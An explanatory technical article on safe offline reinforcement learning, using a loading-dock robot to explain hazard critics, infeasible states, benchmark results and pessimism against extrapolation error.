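# Learning about hazards from passive observation instead of firsthand trial

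## What an agent must know to avoid danger, and what records can show

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a program that makes decisions, learns how to act from the consequences of its own actions. This is a problem when some of those consequences are accidents. Suppose a wheeled robot carries crates across a loading dock, a raised platform with a drop of about a metre where trucks back up to it. A robot that learns only by trial has to drive over the edge to find out about it. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) illustrate the problem with a car and a cliff in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. The conventional agent they trained on a simulated platform without walls fell off over 900 times before it learned not to.

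People seldom learn the hazards of a loading dock by firsthand trial. They watch others work, or they hear about the forklift that tipped over last winter. Machines can learn from similar sources, such as sensor logs, demonstrations, camera footage and accident reports. Researchers in reinforcement learning, robotics and medicine have studied how much a machine can learn about danger from such records without encountering it.

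### Basic terms

A state describes the situation at one moment. For the dock robot, it would include position, speed, heading and perhaps how wet the floor is. An action is what the agent does next, such as braking or turning, and a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The reward is a number that measures progress on the task, such as one point per crate delivered. The agent looks for a policy that maximizes its total reward over the long run.

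Work on safety usually adds a second number, the cost, which marks harm. The designer can then look for the highest reward among only those policies whose cost stays within a limit, which can be zero. Simply subtracting points from the reward for every fall is unreliable. Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that an agent facing a 100-point penalty for a collision may still choose to collide if it expects enough reward elsewhere, or if the designer has scaled the penalty badly. The word hazard covers both a state or event that counts as harm, such as the fall, and a situation that leads to one, such as a fast approach to the edge.

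Firsthand trial means learning what an action does by taking it in the real environment. Passive observation means learning from a record whose content the learner did not choose or influence. The two differ in risk and in the data they provide. An agent that acts in the world influences what it sees next, so if it has no data on the floor near the edge, it can go there. A passive learner has only the data produced by the behaviour policy, the policy followed when the record was made, which is often a human driver's. Bista notes that online learning can be unsafe because the agent explores, while offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from a fixed dataset with no further interaction, can be unsafe because the agent cannot check its guesses about actions outside the data. Many offline methods therefore build in pessimism, scoring actions with little supporting data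 as worse than the data suggest.

### Harm, actions and the point of no return

To stay on the dock for the right reasons, the robot has to know which outcomes are harmful, which actions lead to them, and which states leave no escape. It can know any one of these without the others. A perfect physics simulator would predict the robot's path over the edge to the millimetre without marking the bottom of the truck bay as worse than the platform. Conversely, a robot could have a correct list of harms, with falls at the top, but not know how far it slides when it brakes on a wet floor.

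Knowledge of the point of no return is the least obvious of the three. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from the edge and heading straight for it at 2 metres per second, on a floor so wet that the hardest braking slows it by only 1 metre per second every second. Its stopping distance is v²/2b, where v is its speed and b is the strongest possible braking. This comes to 2 metres, so the robot cannot stop in time. Steering cannot save it either, because with so little grip its tightest turn at that speed has a radius of 4 metres. Even with the hardest braking, it will go over the edge in about 0.6 seconds. Until then it is upright, undamaged and on the platform, with a cost of zero, but its state is already infeasible, meaning that every policy from there ends in harm.

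Roboticists have long had a name for the special case of collisions, the inevitable collision state. *Inevitable collision states* (Fraichard and Asama, 2004) defines it as a state from which the robot eventually collides with a fixed or moving obstacle, whatever path it follows. *The region of inevitable collision* (LaValle, 2020) gives the example of a vehicle 2 metres from a wall at 100 kilometres an hour. It shows that the region of such states in front of an obstacle grows with the square of the speed, and shrinks to the obstacle itself at a standstill. A strip of yellow paint along the dock could not mark this region, because on the wet floor it is half a metre deep for a robot moving at 1 metre per second and 2 metres deep at 2 metres per second.

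*Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) builds on a classical procedure for finding the boundary. The procedure starts with every state in which no harm is present. It removes each state from which no action is certain to lead to another state in the set, then repeats with the smaller set. The first round removes states one step away from an unavoidable fall, the next removes those two steps away, and in the limit only the states from which the agent can stay safe for good remain. An action is then safe if it keeps the agent inside that set. By this test, the robot on the dock made its mistake earlier than a bystander would think. Its last action before it fell was to brake, which was correct. The fatal action came at least a metre further back, when the robot could still have stopped but did not slow down.

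The agent's actions still matter after that point. For infeasible states, *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) aims instead to make future violations as small as possible. The sliding robot should keep braking so that it goes over the edge at about 1.4 metres per second instead of 2.

How long an agent spends in an infeasible state before harm occurs matters a good deal for learning, because records usually mark the harm but not the agent's earlier entry into that state. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025), which separates safe, unsafe and irrecoverable states in offline data, assumes that a violation follows fairly soon after the agent enters an irrecoverable region. That assumption fits the dock but not LaValle's example of a small aeroplane that flies into a branching cave, where the pilot may have many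 turns left to take but no way to avoid a crash. At the other extreme, Rahtz and colleagues describe a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The switch from safe to unsafe is almost instantaneous, so no series of increasingly worrying states warns the learner.

### What each kind of record supplies

Records differ in whether they include the actions people or machines took and whether they include accidents. The table compares what four common kinds of record contain with what the robot needs to know.

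| Record | Which outcomes are harmful | Which actions lead to harm | Where escape ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs with actions and labelled accidents | Yes, for the labelled types | Yes, for actions in the log | An estimate, limited by the escapes that someone tried |
| Logs with actions but no accidents | No | Only the ordinary effects of actions | Proof that some states are escapable, no example of one that is not |
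| Video without actions | Only if accidents appear and the learner has a way to recognise them as harm | What came before the harm, without the control inputs | Rough timing |
| Written accounts of accidents | Yes, over a very wide range | In general terms | In general terms, rarely with speeds or distances |

Intensive-care records, for example, contain both actions and accidents. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses the histories of patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from the MIMIC-III hospital database. Each history ends in either discharge from intensive care or death. The study aims to identify states from which death is unavoidable whatever the treatment, and treatments that may lead there, so it tries to get all the knowledge listed above from one source. The "death" label is imprecise, however. It marks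 the last recorded point before an imminent death, and that point may be hours or days before the patient dies. The label also includes cases in which staff disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop.

The claim that a death was unavoidable also depends on which treatments doctors tried. Even if every recorded patient in some condition died, a drug that none of them received might have saved a few. Wang and Zhang's guarantee that their method will recover a set of safe states from a log has the same limit. It covers only states from which the behaviour policy itself had some minimum chance of continuing safely, so it leaves out any state where the only safe course was one that nobody took.

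Logs without accidents are much easier to get. If the dock's drivers were all careful, their log would still contain plenty of braking on dry and wet floors, and a learner could work out stopping distances from it. Every state from which a driver stopped is also proven to be escapable. But the log contains no falls, so a learner can't use it to distinguish the edge from a painted line that the drivers happened not to cross. Such logs also have survivorship bias, because they mostly record situations that ended well. For some dangers, only accident-free logs can exist. Yin, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *ROBOSHACKLES* that nobody can safely or ethically collect real data of robots injuring people. They used image editing and video generation to turn ordinary robot recordings from the DROID collection into 12,000 training clips of hazardous scenes.

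A camera above the dock might record a fall but would not show whether the driver's foot was on the brake. A forklift whose driver brakes on ice can look nearly the same on film as one whose driver never brakes, although the first was in an infeasible state and the second could have stopped. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) tested how well general-purpose AI models judge such moments. They generated clips of 5 to 10 seconds from hospital injury reports, each passing from a safe situation to an unsafe one, and asked for the last moment at which an intervention could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within 0.75 seconds of the human raters' answer on average. That may be good enough for a child who is about to swallow something, but the dock robot covers its last metre in less time. The raters also had to judge when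 help would have come too late without any measurements of force or friction.

Written accounts cover far more kinds of harm than any log. A US surveillance system collects injury reports from the emergency departments of about 100 hospitals, and *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) used 338,265 cases from a single year to write safety questions for AI models. Jindal and colleagues also tested models with scenarios based on this system. In one, a three-year-old has put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. The model must name the most likely injury, then say how a proposed action, such as alerting the grandmother at once, would affect the risk. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3% at naming the likely injury. The top scores were 74% for judging the effect of an action and 66% for judging how severe the likely injury would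 be after it. At recognising risks in video, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 27 points lower than on text and GPT-5 scored 40 points lower. These results date from September 2025, and developers have since released stronger models, so the gaps between the scores are more informative than their level. The gaps fit the content of injury reports, which almost by definition name the harm but describe the actions before it in only a phrase or two.

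Emergency department records cover only the people who got hurt. They omit the children who put a pill in their mouths and spat it out, and the drivers who took the same corner of the dock at the same speed without falling. A learner can use these records to find out that an accident is possible and roughly how bad it is, but needs other data to learn how likely it is after a given action.

### Imitation and safe exploration

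Learning about hazards from records differs from imitation. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation, the learner adjusts its policy to match the recorded actions as closely as possible. A robot that clones careful drivers will keep away from the edge, and in familiar states it will behave just like a robot that has learned that the drop is dangerous. But nothing in its training represents a fall, or anything else, as bad. Bista notes that small errors in a cloned policy can compound until the agent reaches states that the data hardly cover. If a cloned dock robot drifts too close to the edge, it has no estimate of harm that would make it turn back.

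In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. They trained the models further on safe demonstrations only, then tested them on pairs of tasks that require the same movements but differ in what the movements mean. For example, the robot inserts an object into either a harmless slot or a power socket. As training went on, the models got better at the safe tasks and also carried out more of the hazardous ones. The same pattern appeared when one of the models ran on a real robot arm. A clumsy robot can look safe because it fails at the hazardous task, and the matched pairs make it easy to check for this. The models start from networks that have already learned a great deal about the world from text and images, but whatever they had learned about danger did not reliably stop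 them from carrying out the hazardous tasks.

In safe exploration, the agent still learns by firsthand trial, but under limits on how much harm it may do along the way. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) applies the same cost limit while the agent collects its data and when it is tested afterwards. A dock robot trained this way would approach the edge itself, and unless the limit is zero, it would be allowed some falls. Bista adds that common methods of this type may break the limit while they are still adjusting to it. Passive learning adds no new accidents during training, although the ones in the record have usually harmed someone.

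The two approaches can also depend on each other. Rahtz and colleagues observe that most methods for safe exploration need a starting point, such as a list of the unsafe states, a formula for the constraint, or a baseline policy that is already safe. The robot's designers must therefore have information about the drop before its first careful trip towards the edge, and records are one source of it.

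## Estimating danger from logs that include accidents

Suppose the log of the loading dock covers several years, includes some falls, and records the state, the driver's action and the amount of harm at every step. Safe offline reinforcement learning is the study of how to turn such a log into a policy that does its job without causing harm.

### A limit on average cost

Most methods start from the same constrained problem. Among all policies π, they look for the one that

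maximizes E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ κ and D(π, β) ≤ ε.

E stands for the average over many runs and κ for the cost limit. β is the behaviour policy, D measures how far the two policies differ in the actions they choose, and ε is the largest difference allowed. The limit on D keeps the learner close to actions whose results are in the log.

A common solution is to maximize reward minus λ times cost. An outer loop raises the weight λ, known as a Lagrange multiplier, while the average cost is above κ, and lowers it when the cost is below. An agent that can act in the world counts its accidents to decide which way to adjust λ. An offline learner has to estimate that count from the log, and because the policy, the estimate and λ all change together, an error in one spreads to the others. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement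 Learning*, note that such methods may oscillate or settle on policies that earn almost no reward. They restrict λ to a few fixed values and let a bandit algorithm, which learns which of several options works best, choose among them. Two values already worked well, and more than five added little. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LexiSafe*, instead put the goals in order, so that each round of training lowers the cost before raising the reward. A version for several costs can rank collisions above breaches of traffic rules.

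Both methods still limit only an average, so a policy can stay within the limit and still cause a rare disaster. Say each step the robot spends touching a pallet or lying in the truck bay counts as 1, and the average per shift may not exceed 10. One policy scrapes along a pallet for ten steps every shift. Another has 99 perfect shifts, and on the hundredth it drives off the dock and lies in the truck bay for 1,000 steps. Both average 10, so both satisfy the constraint. If the second policy delivers one more crate, it counts as the better solution.

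Setting the limit to zero would rule out both policies, but this is hard to do with learned estimates, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) explain in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. Cost is never negative, so a safe policy has an expected cost of exactly 0, the lowest possible value. A neural network's estimate is nearly always slightly off, and even a small positive error makes a safe state look unsafe. When they used estimated cost to decide which states were safe, a simulated car meant to drive along a corridor earned less reward than the worst run in its training data, and a simulated drone exceeded its cost limit fivefold.

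### The hazard value

FISOR, the method that Zheng and colleagues propose, sets a condition on every state. It needs a function h(s) that is positive if state s counts as harm and zero or negative if it does not. The hazard value of a state is then

V(s) = min over policies of [max over all times t of h(sₜ)], starting from s.

The inner maximum is the worst moment of the run that follows, and the outer minimum picks the policy that makes that moment as mild as possible. If V(s) is zero or less, some policy stays safe indefinitely; otherwise the state is infeasible. Q(s, a) is the same quantity when the agent must take action a first, and a network that estimates it is called a hazard critic. Because the definition takes a maximum rather than a sum, a long run of safe steps cannot offset one fall.

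The idea comes from Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory that normally requires a model of the system's physics. A learner that has only a log can approximate the hazard value by applying the following update to each recorded step from a state s to the next state s′:

Q(s, a) = (1 − γ)h(s) + γ max(h(s), V(s′)), where V(s′) is the lowest Q(s′, a′) over all actions a′.

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1. If it were 1, the worst value from now on would be the greater of the present value and the worst value still to come. That rule is true, but it does not always correct a wrong guess. A parked robot stays in the same state, so for h = −1 the rule reduces to V = max(−1, V), which holds for any V of −1 or more. With γ = 0.99, the only solution is V = −1.

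A version of the dock with only four states illustrates the update. The states are far from the edge, approaching it at speed, sliding with too little room to stop, and fallen. Let h be +1 for fallen and −1 for the others, with γ = 0.99.

| State | h | Action | Next state | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallen | +1 | Any | Fallen | 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 1 = +1 |
| Sliding | −1 | Any | Fallen | 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 1 = +0.98 |
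| Approaching | −1 | Go forward | Sliding | 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × 0.98 ≈ +0.96 |
| Approaching | −1 | Brake | Far | 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (−1) = −1 |
| Far | −1 | Any | Far or approaching | 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (−1) = −1 |

Sliding scores +0.98 although nothing has happened to the robot yet. In the approaching state, going forward scores about +0.96 and braking scores −1. The state's value is the lower of the two, −1, so it is feasible, and the robot can safely drive into it from far away as long as it then brakes. If every estimate starts at −1 except the one for the fallen state, the first round of updates marks sliding as dangerous and the second marks going forward while approaching as dangerous, even though the logged cost is zero at both points.

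### Learning only from recorded actions

The update calls for the lowest hazard over all actions in the next state, including actions that no driver took there. The critic's scores for those are guesses, and a search for the minimum tends to find a guess that is much too low, which is a case of extrapolation error. FISOR avoids the search by using expectile regression. It trains a separate network for V on the recorded actions alone, with the loss

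w(Q − V)², where w is 0.9 if Q is below V and 0.1 if Q is above V.

With equal weights, V would equal the mean of the recorded scores, but the unequal weights move it towards that of the safest action. If half the drivers braked while approaching and half went forward, the mean score is −0.02 and the expectile is about −0.80, much closer to the correct −1. As the larger weight nears 1 and the smaller nears 0, V approaches the score of the safest recorded action, and the learner never has to score an unrecorded one.

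How well this works depends on h, the number used to represent harm. The benchmark Zheng and colleagues used gives only a cost for each step, so they set h to −1 on safe steps and +25 on unsafe ones. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the predicted hazard values averaged around zero.

In the dock example, suppose a fall is unavoidable and k steps away. If the fall counts as +1, the update gives a hazard value of −1 + 2 × 0.99ᵏ. This drops below zero when the fall is 69 or more steps away, so the critic would classify a doomed state as safe. If the fall counts as +25, the value is −1 + 26 × 0.99ᵏ, which stays above zero up to 324 steps away. However, the larger number makes the critic too cautious. Going forward during the approach now scores about +24.5, and if half the drivers braked, the expectile is about +1.5. The state then counts as infeasible unless at least 73% of the recorded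 actions there were braking, so it can look hopeless merely because drivers often handled it badly.

Wang and Zhang measured errors of this kind on a simulated car steering around a circular obstacle, a problem simple enough to compute the true safe set. FISOR classified 5.5% of the safe states as unsafe, but no unsafe states as safe. Their method, MoViL, follows the classical procedure of removing doomed states round by round, but uses a yes-or-no classifier for each round because its answer does not fade with distance as the discounted number does. MoViL classified 0.6% of the safe states as unsafe, but it also classified 0.4% of the unsafe states as safe, which is the more dangerous mistake.

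### From critic to policy

FISOR builds its policy by weighted imitation of the log. In a feasible state, a recorded action with a positive hazard score gets a weight of zero. Any other action gets a weight of e³ᴬ, where A is its advantage, the estimated gain in reward compared with the value of the state. In an infeasible state, the weights don't depend on reward and are higher for less hazardous actions. FISOR then trains a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an action over several steps, to reproduce the weighted actions. When the policy runs, the model generates 16 candidate actions and the agent takes the one with the lowest hazard score. A dock robot trained this way would not copy the drivers who went forward while approaching, even if they delivered many crates.

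Without the rule for infeasible states, the cost on one navigation task rose from a third of the limit to more than five times the limit. Many states that the critic classifies as infeasible may still be escapable, as the calculation with +25 suggests, so it helps if the policy keeps acting to escape them. The critic is less useful for limiting unavoidable damage. Every violation counts as +25, so a slow fall scores no better than a fast one, and the critic gives better scores to actions that delay the fall. For the sliding robot, that action happens to be braking, which also softens the impact.

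*Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* keeps the hazard critic but replaces the weighted imitation, because exponential weights magnify errors. With a weight of e³ᴬ, overestimating an advantage by 1 makes an action count 20 times as much, so a few bad estimates can dominate training. The paper's method, FOCAL, trains its policy towards slightly altered versions of the recorded actions. It shifts an action in the direction that raises estimated reward if the state and action are both feasible, or in the direction that lowers estimated hazard if both are infeasible. A penalty keeps the result close to what the driver did. FOCAL leaves out recorded actions that look unsafe in a feasible state.

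FOCAL also proposes 16 actions when it runs, but it discards those with a positive hazard score and takes the remaining one with the highest estimated reward. If none remain, it takes the action with the lowest hazard score. It draws less varied proposals close to the boundary of the feasible region. Its generator produces an action in a single pass, so 1,000 steps of a simulated walking task took 1.4 seconds, compared with about 18 seconds for FISOR.

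MoViL uses its classifiers as a safety filter, which overrides a proposed action when it predicts unavoidable harm. A simple policy, cloned from the low-cost runs with the highest reward, proposes an action, and a network trained on the classifiers' labels checks it. If the action fails the check, the agent instead takes whichever of ten candidate actions has the lowest predicted cost.

### Results on the DSRL benchmark

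The standard test for these methods is DSRL, which Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. It contains over 75,000 recorded runs of 38 simulated tasks. In Safety-Gymnasium, cars navigate around hazards and walking robots must keep to a speed limit. In Bullet-Safety-Gym, balls, cars, drones and four-legged robots run along a corridor or circle inside a boundary. MetaDrive is a driving simulator with three levels of road difficulty and three of traffic. The accidents in the record come from firsthand trial, though only in simulation, because Liu and colleagues produced the data by training agents in the simulators under various limits on safety violations. They then thinned out near-duplicates so that the runs range from cautious to reckless.

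DSRL scores reward on a scale from 0, the lowest total in the data for that task, to 1, the highest. It divides the average total cost per run by the limit, so a policy passes if its normalized cost is at most 1. In the original tests, which averaged over three limits per task, the safest approach was behaviour cloning on only the runs that met the limit, which was also one of the simplest. On Safety-Gymnasium, its average normalized cost was 0.60, compared with 2.30 for cloning all runs, and reward fell only from 0.34 to 0.27.

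Later studies used stricter limits. The following results for 26 tasks come from the FOCAL study, which used a limit of 10 for Safety-Gymnasium and 5 for the other two. LSPC dates from 2025, and the methods above it in the table are older.

| Method | How it deals with cost | Tasks over the limit | Reward, Safety-Gymnasium | Reward, Bullet-Safety-Gym | Reward, MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
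| Behaviour cloning | Copies all the data | 26 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| BCQ-Lag | Puts an adjustable price on cost | 25 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| COptiDICE | Limits the expected cost of the states and actions visited | 24 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| CDT | Generates actions to match a target reward and cost | 16 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| CPQ | Treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe | 14 | 0.05 | 0.32 | −0.06 |
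| LSPC | Learns safety constraints within its action generator | 11 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| FISOR | Hazard critic with weighted imitation | 0 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| FOCAL | Hazard critic with altered actions | 0 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.35 |

Only the two methods with a hazard critic stayed within every limit. Chemingui and colleagues had criticised FISOR for its low rewards, and FOCAL earns higher rewards than FISOR on two of the three groups of tasks. But a method can stay within a limit and still achieve little. CPQ met the limit on all nine driving tasks with rewards below zero, which means it earned less than the least successful run in the data. FISOR and FOCAL also scored about zero on the two tasks where a car must reach buttons among hazards.

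A policy can also pass and still commit violations. The hazard value is about avoiding harm at every step, but DSRL scores policies by their average total cost, which has the weakness described above. On MetaDrive, FOCAL averaged 0.70 of the limit, or 3.5 units of cost per run. On one navigation task, its normalized cost was 0.65 with a standard deviation of 1.10 over three training runs. Costs cannot be negative, so with a spread that wide, at least one of the three trained policies must have exceeded the limit.

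Wang and Zhang tested 17 of the tasks, all with a cost limit of 10. MoViL stayed within the limit on every task, while FISOR exceeded it on one, LSPC on eight and CDT on eleven. On MetaDrive, MoViL had an average reward of 0.58 and a cost of about 0.3 per run, both better than the results in FOCAL's own study. Comparisons between studies are rough, though. On the easy road with dense traffic, Wang and Zhang measured a cost of 12.6 for FISOR, whereas Zheng and colleagues had reported about 1.25. FISOR does not use the cost limit in training, so the studies' different limits do not explain the tenfold gap.

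The FOCAL study also checked how often its hazard critic was right. On three tasks where violations occurred, the critic had rated the chosen action as safe at 12.5% to 25.7% of the steps that came before a violation in the same run. Some of these ratings may have been correct, because a later mistake could have caused the violation. Still, the critic misses enough danger that passing the DSRL benchmark doesn't guarantee safety in any particular state. Across five tasks, it also gave false alarms, rating the action as unsafe at 9% to 32% of the steps that no violation followed.

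### What the log has to contain

These results depend on logs that contain many accidents. In three datasets that the FOCAL study examined, fewer than 3% of runs had no cost, which was too few to train on. The researchers instead kept the 20% of runs with the lowest cost, which still averaged between 10 and 19 units each. With this data, FOCAL incurred no cost on any of the three tasks, but its reward fell from 0.81 to 0.46 on one and from 0.83 to 0.27 on another. If the log contained no violations, h would be −1 at every step, and the update would return −1 everywhere, even for a robot with its front wheels over the edge.

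The amount of data seems to matter less. In tests on a few tasks, FISOR stayed within its limits with a tenth of the data, and MoViL did about as well with a quarter of the data as with all of it. These smaller samples came from the same runs, so they still included reckless ones.

Every step in the log also needs a correct cost, because h comes directly from that cost. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of bad labels by marking some high-cost runs as low-cost and raising their recorded rewards. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, CPQ's reward dropped sharply and its cost rose. On the dock, a tilt sensor could label the falls. If the operator also wants the robot to keep its distance from people, someone has to mark each step at which a driver came too close.

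Finally, a critic has to be used in conditions similar to those in which its log was recorded. DSRL tests every policy in the simulator that produced its data, so friction, brakes and traffic behave as they did before. Suppose a new coating on the dock floor halves the robot's braking power, so that its stopping distance at 1 metre per second doubles from half a metre to a metre. A critic trained on the old log would still rate the robot as safe at that speed 0.7 metres from the edge, although it could no longer stop in time.

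Even if the physics stays the same, the learned policy may go to places the drivers seldom went. Yang and colleagues' analysis of LexiSafe shows how this affects safety. Leaving out terms for the size of the network, they prove that with high probability the average cost exceeds the limit by at most a constant times

√C / ((1 − γ)²√N).

N is the number of recorded steps. C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often the learned policy takes an action in a state to how often the behaviour policy does. Quadrupling the data halves the bound, and a ninefold increase in C triples it. With γ = 0.99, the factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000, so the bound is too loose to certify a real robot. If the learned policy ever takes an action in a state where the behaviour policy never would, C is infinite and the bound is uninformative.

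## Actions the log does not contain

Even several years of logs cover only a small part of what a robot could do on the dock. Near the edge, the drivers almost always braked and seldom swerved. Suppose none of them ever lowered a crate so that it dragged on the floor. A neural network trained on the log will still score that action, because it returns a number for any input. If the log contains nothing similar, the number depends on how the network happens to extend the patterns it has learned.

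### How a learner finds its own mistakes

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, named this problem extrapolation error. It is the difference

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q̂(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the true long-run value of taking action a in state s, and Q̂(s, a) is the value calculated from the data. Their study was about reward, but the definition works equally well for hazard. They list three causes. The data may lack the action altogether, or contain it too few times to show how often each outcome follows. Training may also concentrate on situations that are common in the log but that the learned policy will seldom meet.

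That mismatch, called distribution shift, is any difference between d and μ, where d(s, a) is the share of steps in which the learned policy is in state s and takes action a, and μ(s, a) is the same share in the log. A learner can reduce the shift's effect by giving more weight to the recorded steps that its policy will often meet. But as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out, no weighting can supply an action that is absent from the data.

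A learner that extrapolates need not underestimate danger on average, but when it picks the action that looks best, it tends to pick one whose danger it has underestimated. For example, suppose drivers tried each of 20 unusual manoeuvres ten times, and the true chance of a crash was one in ten for every attempt. Each manoeuvre then has a 35% chance of a clean record, so it is practically certain that at least one has a clean record, and the learner will choose such a manoeuvre and expect no crashes.

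The error can then spread to earlier states. In the four-state example, sliding had a hazard value of +0.98. If the critic wrongly gives some unrecorded action in that state a score of −0.5, taking the minimum over actions sets the value of sliding to −0.5. The update for going forward while approaching then gives 0.01 × (−1) + 0.99 × (−0.5) ≈ −0.51, so driving at the edge at full speed counts as safe.

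An agent that learns by firsthand trial would take the action it overestimates, suffer the result and lower its estimate. An agent that learns only from a log can't try the action, so its estimate stays wrong however long it trains. Fujimoto and colleagues gave a standard learning algorithm a million steps recorded from an expert policy for a simulated one-legged robot. The learner soon preferred actions the expert would not have taken, its value estimates grew without limit, and it failed at the task. In another test, the algorithm did much worse than the agent that had collected the data, although both trained on the same steps.

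### Brake or swerve

Suppose the log contains 1,000 similar approaches to the edge. The drivers braked in 990 of them and crashed five times. They swerved in the other ten and never crashed. The raw crash rates are about 0.5% for braking and 0% for swerving, so a learner that chooses the action with the lower rate will swerve.

Ten swerves are weak evidence, however. If swerving caused a crash 26% of the time, there would still be about a one in 20 chance of ten swerves in a row without a crash, because 0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05. So 26% is the 95% upper bound on the crash rate for swerving. The same calculation gives about 1.1% for braking. A pessimistic learner compares the upper bounds and brakes. The bound for swerving would fall below the one for braking only after around 280 swerves without a crash.

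Braking could still be the wrong choice. If swerving is completely safe, the pessimistic robot crashes needlessly once in every 200 approaches. But the learner that relied on the raw rates crashes 20 times as often as it would by braking if swerving causes a crash 10% of the time.

### Forms of pessimism

Most offline methods can't calculate exact bounds like these, because a robot rarely meets precisely the same state twice. They approximate pessimism instead, most simply by staying near the behaviour policy. In Fujimoto and colleagues' method, BCQ, one network learns to generate actions like those recorded in a given state. Another network adjusts them slightly, and the agent takes the candidate with the highest estimated value. Expectile regression, which FISOR uses to avoid scoring unrecorded actions, serves a similar purpose.

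Many other methods add a penalty based on the logarithm of π/β, where π is how often the learned policy takes an action and β is how often the behaviour policy does. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, consider this a weak restraint. The logarithm grows slowly. It is 4.6 for an action taken 100 times as often as the drivers took it, and only 13.8 for one taken a million times as often. Small departures also multiply. If a policy doubles the frequency of some action at each of 20 steps, that sequence becomes about a million times as common as it was in the log. Staying close to the drivers also offers little protection if they were reckless, as the DSRL results of BCQ-Lag, a version of BCQ, showed.

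Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, instead lowers the estimated value of actions that the data do not support. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from ordinary training, which fits the value estimates to the recorded outcomes, and add a term for the network to minimize:

α × (average Q̂ of the actions the current policy prefers − average Q̂ of the recorded actions).

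The network can shrink this term by lowering its scores for the actions the policy selects and raising those for the recorded actions. If the policy selects the recorded actions, the two averages cancel. If it selects an unrecorded action because of an inflated score, the term lowers that score.

For a single decision such as brake or swerve, this lowers the estimated value of a policy by α times the average of π/β − 1 over the actions it takes. If a crash counts as −1 and α is 0.001, the estimate for a policy that always swerves falls by 0.099, from 0 to −0.099, because it swerves 100 times as often as the drivers did. The estimate for a policy that always brakes stays at about −0.005, which is now the higher of the two. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the policy is very likely no higher than its true value. When the method estimates cost or hazard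 instead, the signs are reversed, so it raises the estimates for unfamiliar actions.

Unlike the upper bounds, this penalty depends on how rare an action is compared with the others. With the same α, 10,000 safe swerves among a million decisions would get the same penalty as ten among a thousand. The theory allows a smaller α as the log grows, but the designer has to lower it.

Another approach is to train several networks on the same log from different random starting points and measure how much they disagree. Their predictions tend to agree where data are plentiful and differ elsewhere, so the learner subtracts a penalty proportional to the spread. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained a group of models on a choice between two options, only one of which appeared in the data. The spread was about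 ten times as large for the missing option. However, agreement does not guarantee accuracy, because networks of the same design can all extend a pattern in the same wrong direction.

Methods often combine these ideas. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* keeps actions close to the recorded ones, trains two hazard critics, and uses the higher of their scores. Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, apply pessimism to the actions a learner samples during training. They look near the learned policy for the action with the highest lower bound on its value, which keeps errors from building up. Adding this step to existing offline methods improved results on standard benchmarks.

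### What theory guarantees

The guarantees depend on a coverage coefficient, which theorists also call a concentrability coefficient. It is like the C in the LexiSafe bound, but compares visit shares:

C = the maximum of d(s, a)/μ(s, a).

In the brake-or-swerve example, C is about 1.01 for a policy that always brakes, 100 for one that always swerves, and infinite for one that drags the crate. Dividing the size of the log, 1,000, by C gives 990 for braking and 10 for swerving, the number of times drivers did each. This quotient is the amount of data useful for judging each policy. In longer tasks, the log has to cover each of the policy's steps, but no driver needs to have done all of them in one run.

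Jiang and Xie compare guarantees with and without pessimism. Without it, the bound on how far the learned policy falls short of the best one contains the largest C among all the policies the learner could have chosen. A single badly covered policy can make this bound useless, because the learner might choose that policy by mistake. With pessimism, the learned policy can be compared with any policy, and the bound on the shortfall has the same form as the LexiSafe bound, except that C is the coefficient of the comparison policy alone.

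If the upper bounds are correct, the chosen action's true crash rate is no higher than its own upper bound, which is the lowest upper bound of any action. If braking is the best choice, with a crash rate of 0.5%, its upper bound of 1.1% guarantees that the learner's choice is at most 0.6 percentage points worse. If swerving is best, the guarantee allows a gap of up to 26 points, and if dragging the crate is best, there is no useful guarantee.

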